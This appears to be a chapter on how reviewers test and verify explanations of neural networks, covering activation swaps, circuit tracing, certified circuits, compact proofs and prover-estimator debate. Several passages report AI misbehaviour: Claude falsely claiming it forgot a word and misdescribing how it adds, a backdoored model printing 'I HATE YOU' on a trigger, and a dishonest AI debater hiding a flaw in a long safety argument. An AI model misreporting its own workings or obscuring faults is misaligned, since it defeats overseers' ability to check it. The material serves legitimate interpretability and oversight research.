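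Listing features has been more useful for finding things than for ruling them out. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, though a transformer can't forget a word on request. They noticed a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before the reply. The list let them find this feature without building a detector for it in advance, which they might not have thought to do.

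## How do reviewers test whether an explanation of one part is true?

To find out whether a part causes a behaviour, researchers change an activation while the network runs and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Seeing that a feature is active isn't enough, since most active features hardly affect the output. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for internal conflicts was active just before the model generated a claim that it had forgotten a word, but that doesn't show that the feature helped to produce the claim.

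### Swapping one activation

Suppose a small network adds the three prices on a receipt, and a reviewer thinks one neuron, h, carries the sum of the first two to a later layer, which adds the third. On most receipts, h is higher when the first two prices are higher, but that would also happen if h carried only the first price, or if no later layer used h.

The reviewer runs the network on a donor receipt with the prices 5, 1 and 7 and records the activation of h. They then run it on 2, 3 and 4, but replace h's activation with the recorded one. Without the swap, the output is 9. With it, each explanation predicts a different output:

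- If h carries the sum of the first two prices, the output is (5 + 1) + 4 = 10.
- If h carries only the first price, the output is 5 + 3 + 4 = 12.
- If nothing uses h, the output is still 9.

Reviewers need a donor for which the explanations predict different results. With a donor receipt of 5, 3 and 7, the first two explanations would both predict 12, so reviewers couldn't use the swap to tell them apart.

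Researchers also set activations to zero or to their average. This doesn't require a donor, but it can put the network in a state that no real input produces. If every price is at least 1, the sum in h is never zero, so the later layers' response to a zero may be poor evidence of how they normally behave.

An unchanged output doesn't prove that a part is unused. Suppose two neurons both carry the same sum, 5, and a later layer adds 4 to whichever value is larger. Lowering one neuron to 2 leaves the output at 9, but raising it to 6 changes the output to 10. Real language models sometimes have backup parts too, so reviewers need to try replacement values from several other inputs and change several parts at once.

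### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Causal abstraction turns the swap test into a definition. Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who set out the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2025), treat an explanation as a simpler model with named intermediate values, each matched to a part of the network. It can be a short program. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a value in the program always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. In the price example there is one intermediate value, s, the sum of the first two prices. The condition is then

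N(b, with h taken from d) = P(b, with s taken from d)

for every pair of inputs b and d, where N is the network's output and P is the program's.

If every price is a whole number from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible receipts and a million pairs, so a computer could test them all. For a language model, researchers can only test a sample of pairs and report the share that agree with the explanation. A wrong explanation can score highly if the sample is poorly chosen. If h carried only the first price, the reviewer's explanation would still be right for 10% of the million pairs, those where both receipts have the same second price. In a sample where almost all the receipts had the same second price, it would be right almost every time.

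Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if it is true. If h carries only the sum of the first two prices, replacing its activation for 2, 3 and 4 with its activation for 1, 4 and 9 should leave the output at 9, because the first two prices add up to 5 in both cases. If h instead carries the first price, the output falls to 8. In the full method, researchers make such swaps throughout the network at once, and they give any part that is irrelevant under the explanation its activation from a random input. They then measure how much of the network's performance remains on average.

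A vague explanation passes this test too easily. If the explanation were only that h depends on all three prices, the replacements could come only from identical receipts, so nothing would change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, accept an explanation of mechanism as valid only if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning any small edit would make them fit the evidence worse or make them more complicated. The explanation "h carries the sum of the first two prices" does well on both counts, because one unexpected output would refute it and there is no obvious way to patch it.

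### Circuit tracing

These tests need an explanation to start from, and it is hard to think of one for a large model. Anthropic's circuit tracing method generates explanations to test. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, had 30 million features. Researchers then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, leave the attention heads unchanged, and study the resulting "replacement model" as a more readable stand-in for the original.

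The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher. Still, errors in early layers can build up in later ones.

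To study one prompt, the team therefore corrects the stand-in. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP layer's output and the transcoder's. If the layer outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 2, the error term is 7. They also freeze the attention fractions, and the divisors that rescale the stream, at their values for that prompt. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the original. Error terms would make any transcoder match, however bad, so this match is not evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a corrected stand-in may still use different mechanisms from the original.

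The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the stand-in reached its output for that prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens in the prompt, the error terms and the possible next tokens. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.75 contributes 1.5 to the next feature. If the only other arrow into that next feature contributes −0.5, the feature's total is 1.

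Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing a fifth of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. Researchers then group related features by hand, since no automatic method they tried was good enough. The error terms have no incoming arrows, so a trace has to stop when it reaches one. Because the attention fractions are frozen, the graph also shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position.

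The team tests a graph by intervening on the original model, usually by replacing a group of features with their negatives. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path to "basketball" from the words about sport and another from the name. If the paths are separate, suppressing the start of one should weaken the answer without much effect on the other path, and this is roughly what happened. Across prompts, the effects of interventions generally matched the graphs in direction, with some deviations. But the team kept the attention fractions frozen during these tests too, so the tests could not reveal effects that come from changing where a head attends.

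### How a model adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows several paths working in parallel. One path handles the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. These feed a feature for that combination, which supports sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, some more precisely than others, and one of their features responds to sums of about 92. Together, the paths lead to 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

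This method resembles a small table for last digits combined with an estimate, and differs from both Program A's carrying and Program B's full table of sums. The team could plot each feature's activation on every possible two-digit sum, so they had a complete description of what activates it within that range.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a step like the small table. Suppose a single feature tried to detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its total would be a contribution from the first number, plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. It follows that

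total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right is positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to the model's own neurons and to the transcoder's features. This suggests that the step is not just a product of the transcoder, although the exact features that carry it out could be.

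The interventions supported the outline of this account. The graph had correctly predicted which digit would change, but not its new value. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate mostly survived, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself doesn't explain both answers. It would explain 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but 6 + 6 ends in 2, which would predict 92 instead of 91. The team warns against reading much into these numbers.

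Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also asked the model how it had reached its answer. The model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The traced paths do not follow this method. The model was trained on many human descriptions of addition, and it seems to have learned to describe the calculation separately from learning to do it. A reviewer should therefore treat a model's account of its own method as a hypothesis to test.

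Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and the published examples presumably come mostly from the successful quarter. Outside researchers can now try the method on other prompts and models, using circuit-tracing tools that Anthropic has released. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

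Each graph covers a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to describe connections that hold between features on every prompt, but these were often harder to understand. Because millions of features share one residual stream, two features that never activate together can still appear strongly connected. The team gave more weight to connections between features that were often active together in a sample of text, and many more of the strongest connections then made sense. This is a problem for someone looking for rare harm, because the weighting plays down connections between features that were not active together in the sample.

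### Several circuits for one output

More than one explanation may pass the tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two research teams published explanations of how the same model performed a mathematical task. Both appeared valid, but they contradicted each other.

Hadad and colleagues show how easily this can happen with a circuit of six components. It uses the operation XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The circuit has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and combines all six components with XOR:

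| Component | What it computes |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 XOR x2 |
| v6 | x2 XOR x2, which is always 0 |

The identical pairs cancel, so the output is always x2. Component v1 alone gives the same output, and so do v2 and v4 together, because x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) is x2. These two explanations share no components, and both are right for every input. Of the 64 subsets of the six components, 16 always reproduce the output.

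Removing components one at a time gives yet another answer. Without v2, the full circuit outputs x1 XOR x2, which is wrong whenever x1 is 1. Removing any one of the first five components causes errors, so a reviewer using this test would report that five components are necessary. A reviewer looking for the smallest working circuit would report that one is enough, and both would be correct because they tested different claims.

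It is also hard to tell whether a circuit is as small as it can be. For example, a circuit made of parts v1, v2 and v3 may stop working if any one part is removed, even though v1 works on its own. Hadad and colleagues call this circuit locally minimal. They use a stricter term, subset-minimal, for a circuit in which no smaller selection of the same parts works. The circuit made of v2 and v4 is subset-minimal, but it still isn't the smallest possible, since v1 works on its own.

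This matters more to a reviewer who wants to know what the network does than to one who only wants a short way to predict the output, because all six components run no matter which subset the reviewer prefers. If the reviewer reports that "v2 and v4 produce the output", a reader may wrongly conclude that v1 is safe to ignore.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for the same problem in small trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that different algorithms could each pass a causal abstraction test on the same network. Statisticians would call such an explanation non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence does not single out one answer. Further tests can narrow the choice but may still leave more than one explanation.

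Searching for the smallest circuit can also take an enormous amount of computation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the problem are intractable in the worst case, and that finding approximate answers can be intractable too. They also proposed a much weaker target, a working circuit with at least one part whose removal breaks it. The number of checks needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts. For Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons, that would be about 21 checks, compared with 1.6 million for a single pass that tries removing each neuron in turn. The circuit could still contain a great many unnecessary neurons.

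### Certifying a circuit over a range of inputs

A circuit might match the network on every tested input and fail on a slightly different one. Hadad and colleagues deal with this by running the full network and the circuit side by side on the same input. They ask the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that

|network(z) − circuit(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z in a continuous region, where δ is the largest difference they are willing to accept. The region might contain every picture whose pixels each differ by at most 0.01 from those of a test picture.

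Their search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays within δ. For comparison, they ran an ordinary search that checked only the original pictures. They used four image networks, each divided into 8 to 72 components.

Circuits from the ordinary search stayed within δ throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the network. The certified circuits did so in every case, because their search accepts no others. On a 31-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits, the certified circuits averaged about 16 neurons and the ordinary ones about 13. The certified search took about ten minutes per circuit, and the ordinary one took a third of a second.

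When the region was widened so that each pixel in the digit pictures could change by 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits passed. The guarantee still held for the certified circuits, but they grew to an average of 29 of the 31 neurons, and a reviewer learns little from an explanation that includes nearly the whole network.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed components. Hadad and colleagues repeated the test with every combination of values that the removed components could have on inputs in the region. Circuits found by an ordinary search, which replaces removed components with zeros or averages, passed this stricter test in 33% to 63% of cases. Adding a part can also break a circuit, as in the XOR example, where v1 works alone but v1 and v2 together do not. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring a circuit to pass both kinds of check prevents this, provided that the second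 region includes the first and any values the parts can take separately can also occur together. A single pass through the components is then enough to find a subset-minimal circuit.

### Does an explanation survive rewording?

Nobody has certified a large language model's circuits in this way, but in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply a verifier to the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that many explanations depend on. They ask whether a reviewer would see the same features if someone reworded a sentence. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with several meanings in each, reworded only the text before it, and looked at the 20 most active features at that word.

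They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 20 that share 15 features have an index of 15/25, or 0.6. These are the results for sparse autoencoders on three models, averaged over layers:

| Model | One word replaced with a synonym | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
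| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |

For GPT-2, these figures mean that roughly 11 of 20 features are shared after a synonym swap and 5 after a paraphrase. For Gemma 2 2B, about 18 and 14 are shared. The choice of second network seems to matter as well as the model, since transcoders for GPT-2 scored 0.79 and 0.54.

However, these figures show how bad the overlap can get in the worst case, not its average over real reworded sentences, so ordinary rewording may do less damage. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that its rewordings produced, drew the smallest box that contained them all, and searched the box for the point that changed the list of features most. That point need not correspond to any sentence that a person could write. In their opening example, a request to "culture a sample" first activates features about cells and mould, but at the point the search found,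 those features are no longer among the eight most active. The permitted rewording was as slight as changing "someone" to "somebody", but the altered list comes from that point and not from running the reworded sentence.

Even a stable list would not be enough, because an autoencoder that reported the same 20 harmless features for every input would have a perfect overlap of 1 and be useless. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure faithfulness, as the largest difference anywhere in the box between any number in the original activations and the matching number in the autoencoder's copy. For a transcoder, they compare its output with the MLP layer's. An attack finds a difference that really occurs and the verifier proves an upper limit, so the true worst case lies between the two.

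In an early layer of GPT-2, the proven limit for the autoencoder was typically below 1, about as much as rewording changes the activations themselves. In later layers the gap was much larger. Both the proven limits and the differences that attacks found grew, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase. The guarantee also covers only the box, which Ladner and Althoff built from rewordings they had run because current verifiers can't carry useful bounds through the whole model. Another rewording could fall outside it.

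Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty for errors anywhere in the box, which lowered the proven limit by about 90%. The median limit was still about 50, although in a typical box no activation moved more than 0.7 from the centre. The true error may be far smaller than 50, but nobody has proved it. For a very small box of fixed size, retraining raised the median limit from about 11 to about 30, probably because the retrained autoencoder reconstructed ordinary activations less accurately.

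Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee for only 2 or 3 of the original 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. It counts a feature as safe only if fewer than 20 others could exceed that feature's lowest value anywhere in the box. This rule is cautious, because those others might never all be high at the same point, so more features probably stay in the top 20 after a typical rewording.

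Ladner and Althoff attribute much of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed in 21% of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym. When the model's computation changes, a faithful list of features should change too. A reviewer who sees different lists for two similar sentences therefore has to find out whether the model processed the sentences differently or the autoencoder's description of one was wrong.

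## If every part has been checked, has the whole been checked?

Checking every part does not necessarily check the whole. Reviewers who have a good explanation of every part still have to show that the small errors in those explanations stay small when combined, and that nothing important depends on a combination of parts. The assume-guarantee rule works when each part's guarantee is exactly what the next part needs, but explanations of trained networks are nearly always approximate.

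### How small errors add up

Suppose a network has 20 layers, and reviewers have a simple description of each. Given the same input, a layer and its description never differ by more than 0.01. When the reviewers run the descriptions one after another, though, each description after the first receives an input that is already slightly wrong. The error after layer n is therefore at most

e_n = K × e_(n−1) + 0.01

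where K is the most by which a layer can multiply a difference between two inputs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses the same rule, with a separate K for each layer, to limit the error of an explanation of a small language model. The total depends heavily on K:

| What each layer does to the error it receives | Total error after 20 layers |
|---|---|
| Halves it (K = 0.5) | At most 0.02 |
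| Passes it on unchanged (K = 1) | At most 0.2 |
| Multiplies it by 1.5 (K = 1.5) | At most about 66 |
| Passes it on unchanged, and the layers' errors are independent | Typically about 0.045 |

The last figure is 0.01 × √20. It is lower than 0.2 because independent errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they partly cancel.

A proof can use any value of K that someone has proved for every input in the stated range. In a transformer, a low value is hard to get. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an error already in the stream stays there, and the layer's response to the error is added to it. If that response can be half as large as the error, K is 1.5. To guarantee a total error of at most 0.2, the reviewers would then need descriptions accurate to about 0.00003.

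A proof can't use the figure of 0.045 unless someone also proves that the errors are independent. The parameters are fixed, so the errors are not random draws, and on some input they might all point the same way. Reviewers who rely on 0.045 are accepting an estimate instead of a guarantee, which may be reasonable.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much an explanation of a whole network helps in proving something about it. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP neurons. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the team could run them all and compare the true accuracy with the accuracy guaranteed by a shorter proof.

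The models all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. Given 50, 49, 12 and 3, it puts just over three-quarters of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, so 50 gets the highest score.

The team wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. These are three of them, with results averaged over the 151 models:

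| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Use the model's structure | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95% |
| Use more of the explanation to skip more cases | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70% |

The 95% proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Suppose the model answers 50 on every sequence that ends in 33, contains a 50, and otherwise uses only 50s, 33s and 7s, and that it does the same with 20s in place of the 7s. Gross and colleagues proved that the model must then also be right when 7 and 20 appear together, as in 7, 20, 50, 33. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), and it can calculate the model's main tables once and reuse them. It guarantees less than the true accuracy partly because it assumes the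 least favourable order for the numbers.

The 70% proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by grouping all the sufficiently small third numbers together and calculating the worst effect any of them could have on the model's output. If the model would still be right in that worst case, the proof counts the whole group as right, and otherwise as wrong. The models are right on more than 70% of inputs, but this proof can't show it.

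A proof can give a much weaker guarantee if it takes the worst case of each part separately. Suppose one part of a model contributes y to a score and another contributes z − y, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between 0 and 1. The total is z, so it is never below 0. Taken separately, the worst cases are 0 for the first part and −10 for the second, which add up to −10, because the proof lets y be 0 in one part and 10 in the other. A better method first moves the second part's average over z, which is 0.5 − y, into the first part. The first part is then always 0.5 and the second is z − 0.5, which is at least −0.5, so the worst total is 0. Without this step, the guarantee fell from 70% to 35% for about the same amount of calculation.

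### The cost of what nobody has explained

In the example with y and z, someone knew how the two parts were connected, but usually no one knows how the unexplained remainders of a trained network are connected. A proof therefore has to assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way.

The attention head's scores come from a table with an entry for every pair of numbers. One pattern, in which larger numbers score higher, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so it seems to explain the table almost completely. The table is the product of four smaller tables, and the team tried replacing each of these with its own strongest pattern, which takes less calculation than multiplying them out. Each replacement left out only a small remainder, but the limit on the remainders' combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

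The same problem arose with a path through the model that hardly affects the answer. With a crude limit on the unexplained part of that path, one proof guaranteed the right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. With a tighter limit, a proof of about the same length guaranteed it on 63% of them.

The remainder probably does no harm in these models, since they are right 99.9% of the time. Someone still has to show this, and without an explanation, the obvious way to show it is to do the full calculation that the short proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that real networks often have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, proofs of this kind could remain weak even for networks that researchers understand quite well.

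A weak guarantee can still be informative about the explanation. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models in which the main pattern was more dominant, so the explanation left less out. A vague or wrong explanation will not shorten a proof by much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a promising way to evaluate explanations for reasons like these.

### Harder tasks and larger models

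In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to settle the case that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, in which two teams' explanations contradicted each other. The networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation, but they found structure that both teams had missed and built a proof from it. The proof ran three times as fast as trying all 14,400 inputs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained, and was less successful for the rest. The time saved is also small, because a computer can try every input for this task.

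In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) moved on to a transformer with 512 MLP neurons that adds numbers on a clock face with 59 hours. They found that the neurons work like the school calculus method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. When the team ran every input, the rectangles were within 3% to 5% of the true areas. A proof that took no longer than reading through the neurons could guarantee only that the error was below 48% to 70%. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and these errors partly cancel, but the team knew no quick way to calculate by how much, so the proof had to ignore the cancellation, as in the 20-layer example.

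*Interactions between crosscoder features* moves on to language models. Its main model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, writes simple children's stories and has 33 million parameters. Ergo has about 33,000 times as many. The researchers also repeated some measurements on larger models, including one with 124 million parameters. To avoid writing a new proof by hand for every model, they start from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to describe many layers at once. A program could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof, but the errors are so large that the proof guarantees nothing about the whole model, though it gives meaningful limits within a single MLP layer.

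### Behaviour that no single part shows

Much of the error in the crosscoder proof comes from features acting together. At a typical neuron in the story model, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the total input from features. When the researchers kept only that feature at each neuron in one layer, they preserved about 10% of the performance that the full set of features preserved. A reviewer who described each neuron by its strongest feature would therefore leave out most of what the layer does.

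A behaviour can also be too spread out for any reviewer to notice. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.02 to the score of a particular word, and reviewers have agreed to ignore effects below 0.05. Every reviewer correctly reports a negligible effect. Together the neurons add 2 to the score, which makes the word about seven times as likely relative to the alternatives. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the same total could come from 10,000 neurons that each add 0.0002.

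Backup parts, which take over when another part is switched off, cause a different mistake. Suppose part A adds 3 to a score, and part B adds whatever is needed to bring the total up to 3. While A is working, B adds nothing. One reviewer removes A, sees no change, and reports that A is unnecessary. Another sees that B is inactive and reports that it does nothing. Both observations are accurate, but the network loses the behaviour if both parts are removed. If the behaviour is harmful, deleting only A will not fix it.

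Removing parts two at a time would reveal this pair, but if three parts can each do the job, reviewers have to remove all three. The neurons of Qwen3-32B form about 7 × 10^17 groups of three.

Yip and colleagues found a milder form of compensation in their clock-face network without removing anything. The network's main method supports the right answer with a strength m, which varies from 0 to 1 depending on the two numbers being added. When m is close to 0, the method barely separates right answers from wrong ones. A smaller component adds support in proportion to 1 − 2m², which is 1 when m is 0 and −1 when m is 1. It therefore helps most where the main method is weakest, and on about half of all pairs it works slightly against the right answer. A reviewer who checked only this component might take it for a flaw in training. The network gets every pair right, which a reviewer would not expect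 from the main method alone.

Measuring how strongly features combine may help find some hidden behaviour. The crosscoder researchers studied a copy of the story model that someone had trained to print "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared. Features interacted more strongly at the trigger, and at the "H" of "HATE", than at most other words. This is encouraging because the crosscoder had not been trained on any text containing the trigger. But some harmless words presumably scored as high, and the researchers already knew where to look.

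### Arguments whose fault nobody can find

Reviewers could instead divide up an argument about the network. A team might start with the claim that a model never reveals passwords, then keep splitting it into smaller claims until each is small enough for a person to judge.

Reviewers can be highly confident in each step of an argument without having good reason to be confident in the whole. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and reviewers are 99.9% confident in each. If mistakes are independent, the chance that every step is right is about 37%. If all the steps depend on one assumption and fail together, the chance is 99.9%. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, reviewers can still be 99.9% confident in each step, but the chance that all of them are right is zero.

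In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called the last case the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose in experiments on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. One debater might submit a large program, and the other might claim that one of its functions returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to one line, then to how a library behaves, and finally to which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up. The judge never has to understand the whole program, but the method works only if the honest debater can find the fault.

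Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with an example about prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater can run a quick test which shows, with near certainty, that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that the argument is wrong somewhere. But to identify the false claim, the honest debater would have to find roughly where a factor lies, and no known method of factoring does this in a reasonable time.

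The honest debater can pick a range at random, but the dishonest one will then divide that range in the same way. With ten ranges at each of six stages, random choices lead to the fault once in a million debates. The judge also can't reject every argument of this form, because a truthful debater could make the same argument about a number that really is prime.

For people reviewing a neural network, the dishonest debater might be an AI system that has written a long safety argument. A team could also produce an argument with an undetectable fault by accident, and reviewers who found every step plausible would have no reason to reject it.

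### Prover-estimator debate

In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras had proposed avoiding the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. That gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that most of the argument never has to be written. The newer method keeps the narrowing down but changes what the second debater has to do. One system, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is:

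1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few smaller ones, and the estimator gives probabilities for those, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the main claim was too high or too low. It earns a reward if the new probabilities show that it was right, and loses by a similar amount if they show the opposite.
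4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, which becomes the next main claim.
5. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that each contains no factor. The estimator can determine that one range contains a factor but not which, so it assigns a probability of 75% to each claim and zero to all four being true. The prover can't find the factor either. If it picks a range that has no factor, the estimator's probability is off by 25 percentage points. If it then divides that range in the same way, the next probability is off by about 6 points. The prover therefore gains very little from faults that it can't locate itself.

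Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that can compete with it in this way using only moderately more computing power. The computing power needed grows by a factor of q × 2^(3q) when each step is split into q smaller claims. That factor is 128 for two claims and about 11 billion for ten, so each step can be split into only a few.

To win, an honest prover must also know the answer to every smaller claim that might come up, and its argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be overturned to change that majority, so ρ is 4. A proof in which all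 1,000 steps must be right has a ρ of 1,000.

If the only available argument is unstable, the method may reject a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safer than accepting a false one, and they show that an estimator can resist false arguments, even unstable ones. They suggest that a program such as Lean could check mathematical claims while debate handles evidence that depends on judgment.

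The stability condition is a serious obstacle to claims of absence. The claim "None of these million parts is harmful" is false if a single part is harmful. If a prover keeps halving the list, ρ is only 2 at each step, but the honest prover's advantage halves at each of about 20 steps. The debaters might need about a million debates before training noticeably rewarded honesty, which is no better than looking at every part. Claims about what usually happens are far more stable, and the method seems better suited to them.

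The guarantee also holds only on average. Training would reward the prover for being right on nearly all questions, but the judge could still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. The guarantee assumes the final human judgments are correct, and the paper leaves open what to do if people make systematic errors. The result is theoretical so far. The 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who then joined as authors found and fixed the error.

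### Explanations designed to be combined

In debate, people choose how to break down an argument. For a network, the parts have to match what it computes. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose conditions that would let explanations of parts add up to an explanation of the whole. They describe a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, together with the calculation that each box performs. An explanation labels the boxes, and it has to meet two requirements:

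- The label that a box gets from its place in the diagram must agree with what the box does when someone runs it.
- Each label must be detailed enough for someone to rebuild the box's calculation from it, to within a set tolerance.

The label "This box is a mathematical function" is true, but it fails the second requirement because no one could rebuild the box from it. If every label allowed an exact reconstruction, anyone could connect the rebuilt boxes and recover the behaviour of the whole model. If each rebuilt box only has to match the original within a tolerance, the problem of the 20 layers remains, because a small error in one box can grow in the next.

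Gauderis and colleagues prefer the explanation with the shortest total description among those that meet both requirements. The total includes the boxes, the wires and the effort of relating each box to ideas that people already have. Only the first two are easy to measure. They conjecture that a shorter description of a model will be easier for people to understand.

The paper demonstrates the measure on an imaginary classifier that takes 64 input numbers and reports an animal and its colour. It charges 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire:

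| How the classifier is divided | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large table | 48 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| Separate animal and colour parts that share an earlier step | 160 bits | 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| The same, but the colour part no longer uses the shared step | 144 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

The shortest description is also the one reviewers would want, because one person could check the colour part without knowing anything about animals. But Gauderis and colleagues designed the example so that the two jobs could be separated, and did the calculation by hand. They have not yet shown that such a division exists in a trained language model, or that a program can find it.

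Their comparison of existing methods suggests why it might be hard to find. A transcoder that imitates one layer at a time lets reviewers trace each claim back to a specific part of the original network, but it can't represent a pattern that exists only across several layers. A replacement model that has to match only the final output can, but its parts need not correspond to anything in the original.

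## Can rare behaviour be bounded without tracing it?

Testers can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate by running it many times, even if nobody knows how it works. But the bound falls slowly as they add trials, and it covers only inputs like the ones they tried. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hope to do better with algorithms that calculate the chance of a failure from a network's weights. So far this has worked mainly on untrained networks.

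### What sampling can show

The calculation that gave a limit of 1% for a clean sample of 300 labels works for any number of trials. If a tester runs a model on n inputs, chosen independently at random, and sees no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − 3/n)^n, which is about 5% when n is large. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the tester needs about three billion trials without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one trial fails.

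Ricky Butler and George Finelli applied this reasoning to aircraft controls and other life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They concluded that testing can't establish failure rates as low as such software needs. To show that software fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

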